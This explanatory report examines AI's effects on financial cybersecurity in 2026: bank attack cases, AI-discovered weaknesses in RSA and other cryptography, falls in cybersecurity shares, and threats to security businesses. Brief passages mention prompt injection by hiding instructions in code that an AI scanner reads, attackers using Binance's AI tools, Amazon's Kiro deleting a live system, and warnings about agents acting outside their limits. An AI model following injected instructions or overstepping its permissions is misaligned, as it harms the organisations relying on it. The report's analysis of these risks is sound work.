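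The repository also began to accept a wider range of incidents on 1 February 2023. If there were 100 attacks every year, and the old rules recorded 40 of them and the new rules 60, the recorded total would rise by 50% with no change in the number of attacks. Reporting delays have the opposite effect, making the newest months look quieter than they were. The ECB paper acknowledges both problems, which make the repository a poor tool for measuring what changed after April 2026.

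Banks have reason to keep attacks quiet, since announcing one may frighten depositors, and they may have no duty to tell the public about an attack they stop early. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent successful attacks, which makes them poor evidence of how often banks' defences work.

### Does any case meet the test?

None of these cases interrupted critical services widely enough, or for long enough, to harm the economy.

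| Case | Critical service interrupted | Effect on other firms | Known role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell, 2026 | No; banks suspended some online services | Many banks acted at once, but settlement continued | Helped researchers find the flaws |
| Binance, 2026 | No | No known disruption to payments between banks | Attackers used the company's own AI tools |
| Bybit, 2025 | No; withdrawals continued | Other firms lent it cryptocurrency | None known |
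| C&M Software, 2025 | Pix, for some institutions | Several institutions lost reserves | None known |
| ICBC's brokerage, 2023 | Settlement at one firm | BNY Mellon was temporarily owed $9 billion | None known |

The more worrying features of these attacks have each occurred separately. PHP2Shell affected many banks at once, the ICBC attack interrupted settlement, and Bybit's customers rushed to withdraw. A systemic event would probably need several of these features together, and it would have to outlast the kinds of loans and workarounds that contained these smaller incidents.

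No such event has occurred since April 2026, but that is only mildly reassuring. Even if the new models had raised the chance of a systemic attack to an alarming 10% a year, there would still be a 93% chance of seeing none in the first eight months.

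## Could weaknesses in cryptography found by AI undermine payments?

They could in principle, because almost every electronic payment relies on a few mathematical methods that would take years to replace. The weaknesses that AI developers have published so far affect outdated keys or experimental methods, or exist only in theory. But in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had also found weaknesses in methods now in use. They did not identify the methods, so outsiders cannot assess the danger. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public.

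### What cryptography does in a payment

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature lets the recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it. In symmetric methods, such as AES, both sides share one secret key. In public-key methods, such as RSA and elliptic curves, each user keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. This lets two computers with no previous contact set up a secure connection.

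RSA relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its two prime factors. Suppose a bank picks 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55, along with the number 3. It calculates (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 and takes 27 as its private key, because 3 × 27 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40. To sign the message 2, the bank raises 2 to the power 27, divides by 55 and sends the remainder, 18. Anyone can check the signature by cubing 18 and dividing by 55, which leaves a remainder of 2. A forger who splits 55 into 5 and 11 can work out the private key, but the numbers in real keys are hundreds of digits long.

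When a customer inserts a chip card, the terminal may check a public-key signature, such as an RSA signature, to confirm that the card is genuine. The terminal then usually requests approval from the customer's bank, which verifies the card using a secret key that only the bank and the card hold. Someone who broke RSA could make a fake card that an offline terminal, such as one on an aeroplane, would accept, but the bank would still reject the card if the terminal requested approval.

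In an online banking session, the browser checks a signature to confirm that it has reached the real bank. The browser and the bank's server then agree on a temporary symmetric key. An attacker who could forge the signature might impersonate the bank and collect passwords.

Forged messages between banks would be the most serious result of such weaknesses, since large payments are often final. The sending bank signs each payment instruction with a private key, which it normally stores in a tamper-resistant device called a hardware security module. A forger who broke the signature would still need access to a closed network such as SWIFT.

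### Google DeepMind's results on 1,024-bit RSA

On 6 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two ways to attack RSA with 1,024-bit keys more efficiently. Keys of this size are numbers of just over 300 digits. WATTBA's *DeepMind* (2026) describes both methods.

The first concerns padding, the fixed data that many systems add to a message before signing it to make forgery harder. The attack works only if the attacker can submit chosen messages to the signing device. If the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more, the padding gives no extra protection against mathematical shortcuts. On a 1,024-bit test key, the agents' program matched an earlier academic result that took 3.5 times as much computing time. The program needed less than a thousandth of the computing power required to break the key itself. Forgery is harder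 if the attacker controls only 32 bytes, a quarter of the block. DeepMind estimates that its new method for this case is about 1,600 times better than the previous best, but that figure is based on theory, not a test.

The second makes it cheaper to break many keys of the same length, because an attacker can reuse one large calculation for all of them. DeepMind says its method cuts the average cost of breaking each additional key about 30-fold. If breaking an extra key used to cost $3 million, it would now cost $100,000, which matters to an attacker with hundreds of targets.

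DeepMind attacked no real systems, and it considers RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more secure (Kovacs, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, 2026). A separate method for forging RSA signatures, published in September, gives some reason for caution about longer keys. It is practical against 1,024-bit keys, and in some uses it leaves 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys weaker than experts had estimated (TechSpot, *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key*, 2026).

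A rich attacker could probably break a 1,024-bit key even without DeepMind's methods. In September 2026 a team at the AI company Cognition used its coding system, Devin, to split an 862-bit number in about three weeks, for roughly $400,000. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts the cost for 1,024 bits at $30 million. AI sped up the engineering, but the team used a long-established algorithm, the number field sieve. For a number N, its running time grows roughly as:

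**e^(1.92 × (ln N)^⅓ × (ln ln N)^⅔)**

The table applies this formula to other key lengths.

| RSA key length | Work compared with 1,024 bits | Cost at September 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 862 bits | about 1/80 | $400,000 |
| 1,024 bits | 1 | $30 million |
| 1,408 bits | about 7,000 | about $200 billion |
| 1,984 bits | about 400 million | over 100 times yearly world output |
| 2,048 bits | about 1.2 billion | over 300 times yearly world output |

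Faster chips and better engineering would barely dent the last two rows. A better algorithm could change them completely.

### The keys that payment cards use

The EMV specifications, the card industry's standard for chip cards, limit RSA keys to 1,984 bits, roughly the most that fits into one message between a card and a terminal. That is slightly below the 2,048 bits that DeepMind calls secure, but by the formula a 1,984-bit key is only about three times easier to break than a 2,048-bit key.

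The card network signs the key of each bank that issues cards, and the bank signs the key of each card. A key can be no longer than the key that signs it, so cards often have the shortest keys. The networks' own 1,024-bit keys expired at the end of 2009, but the specifications still allow short keys on individual cards. Few criminals would spend $30 million to copy one card for offline use. A bank's key would be worth more to criminals because they could use it to forge any of that bank's cards, though online approval would still stop the forgeries.

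Terminals encrypt PINs with symmetric methods, usually AES or the older Triple DES, and the bank's hardware security modules decrypt them. Symmetric keys are much shorter than RSA keys of the same strength, and cryptographers consider a 128-bit AES key about as strong as a 3,072-bit RSA key. DeepMind's results do not apply to AES, but AI has made some progress in attacking it too. In July 2026 researchers using Mythos Preview found a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the attack affected no production systems.

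For banks, the more likely danger from the 1,024-bit results is an old device or internal system that nobody has updated. A bank cannot rule this out until it knows which keys all its equipment uses.

### Why the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't break RSA

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to determine whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. The new algorithms' running time grows more slowly than that.

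RSA never depended on the hypothesis. The number field sieve already takes less than exponential time, and engineers chose today's key lengths with it in mind. An attacker could rewrite breaking a 2,048-bit key as a 3-SAT problem, but encoding it using ordinary long multiplication would take around a million variables. Even an algorithm that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(√n) steps, an enormous improvement on exponential time, would need about 2^1,000 steps to break the key, while the number field sieve needs about 2^117.

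*What AI Cannot Solve* (2026) argues that what matters for cryptography is whether new algorithms make particular attacks feasible at the key sizes people use. The 3-SAT result did not make attacks on RSA feasible, but it showed that AI can find fast algorithms where many specialists expected none to exist. A fast algorithm for factoring now seems less far-fetched as a result.

### The undisclosed weaknesses

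In late November, rumours spread that an AI lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA. Germany's federal cybersecurity office said on 30 November that it was examining the claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). Two days later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The NSA cited recent discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government.

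On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that each had independently discovered weaknesses in cryptography now used across the internet. The weaknesses are mathematical, so patching software would not remove them. The companies said the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, and that they would not publish their methods.

Without those methods, outsiders cannot tell how serious the weaknesses are. Suppose breaking a key should take 2^128 steps. An attack that takes 2^100 would be a major mathematical result but would need too much computation for anyone to run, while criminals could run one that takes 2^60 on rented computers. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that in July the AI model Mythos Preview cut the work of breaking the smallest test version of HAWK, an experimental signature method, from about 2^64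 steps to 2^38, a 67-million-fold reduction. HAWK's designers withdrew it from consideration as a US standard.

Experts have tried to guess which methods are affected. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes two of them:

- Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, thinks that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts believed, and that RSA might serve as a stopgap.
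- Matthew Prince, who runs Cloudflare and says the company was briefed, advises people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

Neither view settles the question, because Valsorda was reasoning from public hints and Prince may simply be cautious. If Valsorda is right, the card industry has a particular problem because newer EMV specifications offer elliptic curves, including a 256-bit one, as a replacement for RSA.

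British officials also said there was "no immediate threat". American agencies ruled out an "immediate and widespread threat", which would not exclude a danger to a few valuable targets. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official who said more bluntly, "Bank accounts are not being drained." The companies had planned to move their systems to post-quantum methods several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems moving earlier. This suggests that they take the problem seriously but expect to have some time.

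Bitcoin fell sharply during the week of warnings. Its owners are more exposed to weaknesses in cryptography than bank customers are, because anyone who can forge an owner's signature can spend the coins, and no bank can reverse the transfer.

### The reported request for a pause

The New York Times reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to limit later work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). In a joint statement, the companies did not mention a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

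Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs* that the NSA said on 8 December it was not slowing AI down. Both this denial and the earlier reports could be true, since the agency could ask for a pause in code-breaking research without trying to slow AI in general.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who has won the Turing Award, argued on 4 December for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Her argument is persuasive for finance. A pause of a few months would be of little use to banks, which need years to change their cryptographic methods and need to know which ones are weak before choosing replacements. The strongest argument for a pause is that spies or thieves could steal the research, but labs can reduce that risk by limiting who sees it.

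Secrecy also makes it hard to check anyone's judgement. The NSA protects American systems but also gathers foreign intelligence, so it may benefit from weaknesses that others have not fixed. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, could provide a check. It has already assessed some of Anthropic's published findings.

### Replacing a broken method

A software company can patch an ordinary bug on its own, but replacing a cryptographic method requires a change at both ends of every connection. A new kind of card signature is useless until terminals can check it, and terminals must accept the old kind until the last old card expires. If a bank has 10 million cards that each last four years and replaces them only as they expire, 2.5 million old cards will still be in use after three years.

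The new signatures are also much larger. The smallest version of ML-DSA, the main US post-quantum signature standard, produces signatures of 2,420 bytes, compared with at most 248 bytes for RSA on a chip card. The card industry would therefore have to redesign the messages between cards and terminals. Some equipment cannot be changed, and DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* that the NSA has warned that certain products on sale today may be impossible to secure later. Online banking can move faster, because browsers update automatically and the main ones already support post-quantum methods for agreeing keys.

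The US standards agency, NIST, plans to discourage today's RSA from 2030 and prohibit it in government standards after 2035. In January 2026 a G7 group of financial authorities suggested similar, non-binding dates for finance, with 2030 to 2032 for the most critical systems and 2035 for the rest. Both plans were a response to quantum computers, and even 2030 could be too late if the undisclosed weaknesses become practical to exploit.

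The move should also help against these weaknesses, because the new standards rely on different mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), argued in July that AI had become good at code-breaking at almost the best possible time, since the world was already changing its methods. But he made an exception for the possibility that AI undermines all the hard problems on which the replacements rely. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on the new standards, which independent cryptographers called impractical. Banks can protect themselves by using an old and a new method together, so that an attacker has to break both. They can also build systems in which methods are easy to swap. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) calls this ability the real measure of readiness.

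If an attack became practical before banks had finished replacing vulnerable cryptography, they could require online approval for every card payment and switch to whichever older cryptographic method still seemed safe. Payments between banks would be harder to protect. If banks could no longer trust the digital signatures on payment instructions, authorities might have to suspend the interbank payment system while engineers replaced the signature method.

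## Why did cybersecurity shares fall, and what does the fall show?

Cybersecurity shares fell three times in early 2026, each time after news about an Anthropic product, because investors feared that AI would do work customers now pay security companies for. The falls were brief for the largest companies. CrowdStrike's shares recovered within two weeks each time, and by December they had more than doubled since the start of the year.

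### The three falls

At 1 p.m. New York time on 20 February, Anthropic announced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a company's source code for flaws and suggests fixes. Investors began selling cybersecurity shares within minutes, according to Benzinga's *Cybersecurity Stocks Are Cratering On AI Threat* (2026). JFrog, whose products check the components in a company's software, lost about a quarter of its value. A fund that holds cybersecurity shares fell 4.9% to its lowest level since November 2023, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic releases Claude security tool, cybersecurity stocks plummet* (2026).

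Cybersecurity shares fell a second time on 27 March, after Fortune reported that Anthropic had left draft documents about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, where anyone could read them. The drafts ranked Mythos above all the models Anthropic then sold, according to ShareCompare (2026).

Anthropic officially announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, rose that day and the next, then fell sharply on 9 and 10 April. The table shows closing prices from Stoculator's *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (CRWD) NASDAQ* (2026) and *Palo Alto Networks, Inc. (PANW) NASDAQ* (2026), with changes from the previous trading day.

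| Date | CrowdStrike | Change | Palo Alto Networks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | $369.58 | −5.9% | $147.02 | −6.0% |
| 7 April | $423.23 | +6.2% | $169.87 | +4.9% |
| 8 April | $426.51 | +0.8% | $173.78 | +2.3% |
| 9 April | $394.68 | −7.5% | $166.99 | −3.9% |
| 10 April | $379.02 | −4.0% | $155.73 | −6.7% |
| 13 April | $402.24 | +6.1% | $162.51 | +4.4% |

Shares in other security companies also fell on 9 April. Zscaler closed down 11.4% at $122.21, Cloudflare down 8.6% at $193.15, and SentinelOne down 5.4% at $12.78, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*.

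Published figures for CrowdStrike's February fall vary because they cover different periods. The shares closed at $388.60 on 20 February. Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity* gives a fall of 7.3%, measured from that day's opening price, and Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026) gives nearly 8%, measured from the previous day's close. Benzinga's figure of nearly 17% runs to 24 February, when the shares closed at $350.25. CSIS's *AI-Driven Code Analysis* gives around 11% for 23 February alone, but the fall between closing prices was 9.8%, so CSIS may have used a price from earlier in the day.

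### How an event study works

A share may fall simply because the whole market is falling. An event study tries to remove that part. Researchers measure how the share usually moves with the market, using a period before the event, and compare what happened with what they would have expected:

**abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)**

Here b is how strongly the share responds to the market, and a is its average change on a day when the market does not move. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.2. If the market falls 1%, the share should fall 1.2%. If it actually falls 7%, the abnormal return is −5.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over several days.

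The result is harder to interpret when a share is volatile. CrowdStrike moved by more than 3% on seven of the 19 trading days from 24 February to 20 March, so a 3% move in April would need no special explanation. The method also cannot show which news moved a share. The February fall is the easiest to attribute because the selling started within minutes of the announcement. In April the shares rose first and fell two days later, so other causes are harder to rule out.

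### The BIS study

Aldasoro and colleagues applied this method to the April announcement. For the market they used the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by large technology companies. They estimated each share's usual behaviour from 2 December 2025 to 20 March 2026, ending a week before the leak, and then measured cumulative abnormal returns from 6 April, the eve of the announcement. They compared three groups:

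- a fund of cybersecurity shares, known as IHAK
- CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, as security companies with access to Mythos Preview
- other security companies, which the bulletin does not name.

They found that the cumulative abnormal returns of several security companies "fell sharply". They give no percentages in the text, only a graph with a scale from 0 to −40%.

Closing prices suggest a modest loss for the two partners. On 10 April CrowdStrike was 4.9% below its 6 April close and Palo Alto was 3.8% below. By 13 April both were slightly above their 6 April closes. The abnormal loss, which is the loss relative to the return expected from the market's movement, could have been larger if the market rose. For example, if the Nasdaq 100 had gained 4% by 10 April and CrowdStrike normally moved 1.2 times as much as the index, its abnormal return would have been −9.7%, with about half of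 that coming from a missed gain rather than a fall in the share price.

The partner group has only two companies, so news about either one can change the group's average a lot. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether access to Mythos protected a company's shares.

The estimation period also includes the February fall, which may have distorted the estimate of normal returns. Palo Alto's shares closed at $190.13 at the end of November (StatMuse, 2026) and had lost about 14% by 20 March. If market movements explained none of that loss, the model's estimate of a normal return would be a loss of 0.2% a day, and it would understate a week's abnormal loss by about one percentage point.

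A bigger weakness is that other software shares fell at the same time. On 9 April the data company Snowflake lost 11.8% and ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, lost 7.9%, although the main market indexes rose. Both have growing security businesses, but most of their sales come from elsewhere. Comparing security shares with the Nasdaq 100 does not remove the effect of a shock specific to software companies. Suppose software shares as a group fell 6% that day and CrowdStrike normally moved in line with them. Only 1.5 points of its 7.5% fall would then be specific to security. Also comparing security shares with an index of software shares would have helped to separate the security-specific fall from the wider fall in software.

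### Obsolete products, better customers or indiscriminate selling?

If investors expected AI to make security products obsolete, the companies whose products most resemble Anthropic's tools should have fallen most. JFrog and Tenable, which sells software for finding vulnerabilities, fit this pattern. Tenable was down 8.3% during trading on 27 March, when CrowdStrike was down 5.4%. But Okta, which manages logins, a job that a code scanner does not do, also fell about 9% on 20 February.

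Forrester, a research company, called the falls at companies such as Okta and CrowdStrike "sentiment contagion". Barclays analysts said the sell-off "seems incongruent" because they did not see the new tool as competition for any company they covered. But Forrester also expected AI companies to automate more security work later, including detecting attacks and sorting alerts. An investor who shared that view had a reason to sell CrowdStrike shares in February, even though the company did not sell code scanning.

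Aldasoro and colleagues mention a more benign explanation in a footnote, which is that customers may buy fewer security products because AI lets them defend themselves. Like obsolescence, this would reduce the companies' sales, so the shares would fall under either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers would need to know what customers did with the money they saved and whether attackers broke into customers' systems less often.

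Indiscriminate selling seems the best explanation for most of the fall at the largest companies. It explains why companies that did not compete with Anthropic's tools also lost value, and why shares recovered so quickly. CrowdStrike's shares were at about $422 before the February announcement and closed above that on 5 March. On 1 April they passed their price from before the leak, and on 20 April they passed their 8 April price. A quick recovery does not prove that the sellers were wrong, since good news may have arrived in the meantime, but two weeks is a short time to learn whether a product is becoming obsolete.

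### Why didn't more danger raise the shares?

More attacks should lead to more spending on security. On the day of the leak, analysts at the investment bank Stephens argued that models like Mythos might increase threats rather than reduce the need for security, according to *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble* (Kumaresan, 2026).

But security companies benefit only if they receive enough of the extra money. Suppose customers spend $100 million on security, half of it with these companies. As threats grow, customers raise their total spending to $130 million, but more of it goes to AI models and their own engineers, so the security companies' share drops to 35%. Their sales fall from $50 million to $45.5 million, even though total spending has risen by 30%.

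By autumn, investors appeared more confident that security companies would get the money. *7 Cybersecurity Stocks Riding the AI Security Boom* (Castellano, 2026) attributes a September rise in security shares to warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI about AI agents acting outside their limits. On 15 September, CrowdStrike rose about 3% while technology shares fell (Moadel, 2026, *CrowdStrike Advances 3% as the AI Security Bid Outruns a Falling Tech*). CrowdStrike had also reported record growth in new subscriptions in August, which gave investors sales figures to consider alongside their fears.

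### Share prices up to December 2026

CrowdStrike evidently split each share into four between 15 May and 3 August, so the table adjusts its prices. Equibles' *CRWD · CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc* (2026) lists the lowest close of the past year as $87.56, exactly a quarter of the price on 24 February. Without the adjustment, the closing prices of $594.08 on 15 May and $202.54 on 3 August would suggest that the share had lost two thirds of its value.

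| | 10 April | 12 October | Early November | 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | $95 | $262 | $217 | $272 |
| Palo Alto Networks | $156 | $401 | $350 | about $462 |

The October prices come from Moadel (2026), *CrowdStrike Is Up 124% in 2026, Fortinet Is Up 142%*. Palo Alto's December price is an estimate based on its opening price and the 14.17% rise for the day in *Defense Stocks Wrap Up December 3, 2026* (2026).

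The largest companies did much better than the rest of the sector. By 12 October, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Fortinet had each gained 118% to 142% since the start of the year, while a broad fund of cybersecurity shares had gained 52% and a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 had gained 21%. Their recovery therefore doesn't show that companies selling code scanning recovered too.

Technology shares then fell heavily, and security shares fell with them. CrowdStrike fell 17% between 12 October and 6 November. By 2 December it was about 9% below its October price, while the Nasdaq 100 was down about 11%, so the wider market's fall can account for CrowdStrike's whole loss. Palo Alto had already recovered. Fortinet was still down 23%, which the market's fall would explain only if Fortinet's shares normally move about twice as much as the index.

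On 3 December, shares in the big security companies rose by 11% to 14%, while the Nasdaq 100 rose only 1%. The rise followed the American government's warnings about encryption and a joint statement by large technology companies urging organisations to upgrade quickly, according to MarketWatch's *Cybersecurity stocks jump and bitcoin slumps after Big Tech warns of encryption* (2026). TheStreet Pro's *Palo Alto, Cloudflare Soar as NSA Warns of Cryptography Collapse* (2026) suggested that the shares might be rising before the evidence justified it. That caution seems fair because companies that detect intruders will not necessarily earn much from replacing encryption.

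Zscaler had the largest rise, 14.2%, but its price now mostly follows CrowdStrike's, so its rise adds little further evidence. On 23 November CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler for 1.135 of its own shares per Zscaler share, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026). At the 3 December close, the offer was worth about $308.55 a share, and Zscaler closed at $302.64.

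Other software companies did not share in the rally. Salesforce was down 11% that morning, after publishing its results, and ServiceNow was down more than 5%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity stocks surge at the open while Salesforce drops 11%* (2026). In April investors had sold security and other software shares together, but by December they were treating AI as a threat to some software companies and a source of business for others.

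### What a share price can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn over many years, including in outcomes they think unlikely. Suppose a security company is worth $100 a share if its products stay useful and nothing if AI replaces them. If investors raise their estimate of the chance of replacement from 5% to 12%, the price drops from $95 to $88. This 7.4% fall is about what CrowdStrike's shares lost on 9 April, yet investors in the example still see an 88% chance that the products stay useful.

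The spring falls are therefore good evidence that some investors became more worried about future profits, but they are only weak evidence that profits would fall. The later gains are also weak evidence of future profits, and they could reverse if AI companies start to win customers from security companies.

A lasting fall could make hiring and acquisitions harder for security companies, which often pay staff partly in shares. CrowdStrike, for example, is using its shares to buy Zscaler. A fall that reverses in two weeks has little effect on either, and it does not stop a company from monitoring a bank's network.

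Share prices are an even poorer guide to whether customers are safer, because security companies can lose business when software improves and gain it when attacks increase. The rally on 3 December benefited CrowdStrike's shareholders, but it followed news that encryption protecting payments might be weaker than experts had believed, which was not good for the banks that buy CrowdStrike's products.

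## Which security businesses does AI threaten, and which does it help?

AI threatens code scanning most, because models can now do much of that work and AI developers include scanning in products that many companies already buy. AI has also disrupted bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies that protect live systems are in a stronger position because customers pay them for installed software, attack data and on-call staff as well as analysis. The largest of these companies have kept growing since April 2026.

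### What each business sells

| What customers buy | What a model can now do | What it cannot yet do reliably by itself | What else customers pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code scanning, which searches source code for flaws before release | Find flaws and draft fixes | Tell whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a live system | Repeatable results and records for auditors |
| Vulnerability management, which tracks known flaws across a company's machines | Rank flaws and suggest repairs | Notice a machine that nobody has connected to it | An up-to-date inventory and data on which flaws attackers use |
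| Penetration testing | Carry out long attacks on a test network | Judge what is safe to try on a live payment system | Accountable people and insurance |
| Bug bounties | Find and report flaws in large numbers | Decide what a disputed report is worth | Many outside researchers with different habits |
| Device protection, which blocks attacks on laptops and servers | Explain alerts and write detection rules | Check every program on every machine at full speed | Software on each machine and data from attacks on other customers |
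| Identity control, which manages logins and permissions | Spot unusual logins and excessive permissions | Replace the system that approves each login | A service that works at any hour |
| Monitoring and incident response | Sort alerts and reconstruct an attack | Take responsibility for disconnecting a bank's servers | Staff on call and contractual liability |

An AI model can cut the cost of a security service without replacing it. Suppose a bank pays a company $1 million a year for monitoring, of which $400,000 covers analysts who sort alerts. If a model does three quarters of the sorting, the company saves $300,000, less the cost of running the model. The company can keep the saving or lower its price, but the bank still needs someone it can call at any hour.

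AI also gives security companies more to protect. A company that lets AI agents read files and make purchases has to control what each agent can access, much as it does for employees. Forrester expects detecting abnormal behaviour by machines to become more important as agents spread. This should help companies that sell identity controls and monitoring, unless AI developers build equally good controls into the agents.

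### How Claude Code Security differs from a rule-based scanner

A conventional scanner compares code with a list of known dangerous patterns. For example, it might flag any place where a program puts a user's text straight into a database command. The scanner is fast and gives the same result each time, but it misses flaws that don't match any pattern on its list.

Suppose a banking website has one file that checks whether a customer has logged in and another that fetches a statement by account number. Neither file contains a dangerous pattern. But if no code checks that the account belongs to the customer, anyone who logs in can change the number and read a stranger's statement. To find this flaw, a scanner has to analyse how the two files work together and detect that a check is missing.

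Anthropic designed Claude Code Security for this kind of problem. According to CSIS, an American think tank, it follows data through a program and examines how the program's parts interact. It then checks its findings in several stages to remove false alarms, rates each one for severity and confidence, and proposes a fix that a person must approve. Developers using the tool with Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly found more than 500 flaws in open-source programs, some of which experts had missed for decades.

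The version that Anthropic released in February 2026 analysed only source code, which made it hard to determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the running program. Many break-ins also depend on weak settings or stolen passwords, which are not in the code. CSIS adds that an attacker could try to manipulate the scanner, for example by hiding instructions to the model in the code. A rule-based scanner would not follow such instructions, which is one reason to keep both kinds.

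CSIS expected AI to do the most harm to Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck, which sell code scanning and related tools. It also expected less demand for analysts who sort the findings by hand. Forrester agreed on which products were at risk, but put more weight on how AI developers sell their tools. Google had already introduced CodeMender, OpenAI had introduced Aardvark, and Anthropic had included its tool in an existing subscription.

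A bundled tool can win customers even if it is slightly worse than a separate product. Suppose a company already pays an AI developer for a coding assistant that includes a scanner. The scanner finds 90 of the 100 flaws in the company's code, and a separate product costing $100,000 a year finds 95. The separate product then costs $20,000 for each extra flaw it finds. Finding some of those flaws might be worth far more than that to a bank, but a finance director looking for savings could reasonably cancel the separate product.

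Established scanning companies have better prospects with old software than with new. Forrester thinks AI agents can find flaws, fix them and test the fixes in new code that AI wrote and maintains, but cannot yet repair old systems at scale without people. Most companies don't know their old code well enough to let a model make large changes to it. Forrester also cites a Financial Times report that Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and recreating a live system. Amazon blamed a user for giving Kiro too many permissions. Banks have old systems and a low tolerance for outages, so they will probably be among the last customers to drop specialist products.

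Forrester thinks Anthropic's main aim is to make customers trust the code that Claude writes, and doubts that it wants to take over the market for code scanning. Snyk and Checkmarx could still lose business, since a company that earns its money from coding assistants can afford to give a scanner away. Customers might still want an independent check, because a model that made a mistake when writing code could miss the same mistake when reviewing it.

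### Bug bounties and penetration testing

Bug bounties rely on outside researchers having skills that a company lacks, and AI weakens this advantage while increasing the number of reports. Aldasoro and colleagues write in a footnote to their bulletin that most programmes are reducing payouts and that companies are reconsidering the whole model. Their source is a blog post by Aikido, which sells security products, so "most" may be an exaggeration.

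Some bug bounty programmes have closed, including curl's and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. But curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026, more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The main complaint from curl's maintainers at the time was about worthless reports, many of them written by AI, so the trouble began with weaker models and careless users.

Valid reports can strain a bug bounty programme too. Suppose a company pays $1,000 each for 20 valid reports a month, or $20,000. If AI raises the number to 200, the company must pay $200,000 a month, or cut the reward to $100 to keep spending the same. At $100, a researcher who spends a week on each flaw will stop, while someone who runs a model overnight may continue. The company would then be paying outsiders for flaws it could find by running the model itself. It would do better to scan its own code first and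 save large rewards for flaws the model missed.

A penetration test is harder to replace because many clients want to know whether their own staff would notice an attack, as well as what flaws they have. Mythos Preview could take over AISI's simulated company network, but nobody was defending it, so the exercise did not test this. Testing live systems also requires caution. EU rules require the largest financial firms to have their live systems tested periodically, and outside testers must carry professional indemnity insurance. A bank could claim compensation from a testing company whose model crashed its payment system, but not from the model itself.

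AI will probably take over simple security tests, which many companies buy once a year, and make it affordable to run them every week. Testing companies could earn less from each test but do more of them. Specialists who plan attacks on live systems should keep their work for longer.

CSIS expected the testing of running software to grow because code scanning can't show whether a flaw is exploitable. It said Invicti, StackHawk and Rapid7 would probably benefit.

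### What companies have reported since April 2026

Rapid7 did not grow. The table compares it with four other listed companies, using the quarter to June for Rapid7 and the latest quarter for each of the others.

| Company | Main products | Quarterly revenue | Change from a year earlier | Latest full-year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks | Network security, monitoring, identity | $3.44 billion | +39%, partly from acquisitions | Raised in November |
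| Fortinet | Firewalls and related services | $2.08 billion | +20% | Raised in October, but cut for services |
| CrowdStrike | Device protection, monitoring | $1.58 billion | +28% | Raised in November |
| Tenable | Vulnerability management | $276 million | +9.5% | Raised slightly in July |
| Rapid7 | Vulnerability management, monitoring | $211 million | −1.5% | Unchanged in August |

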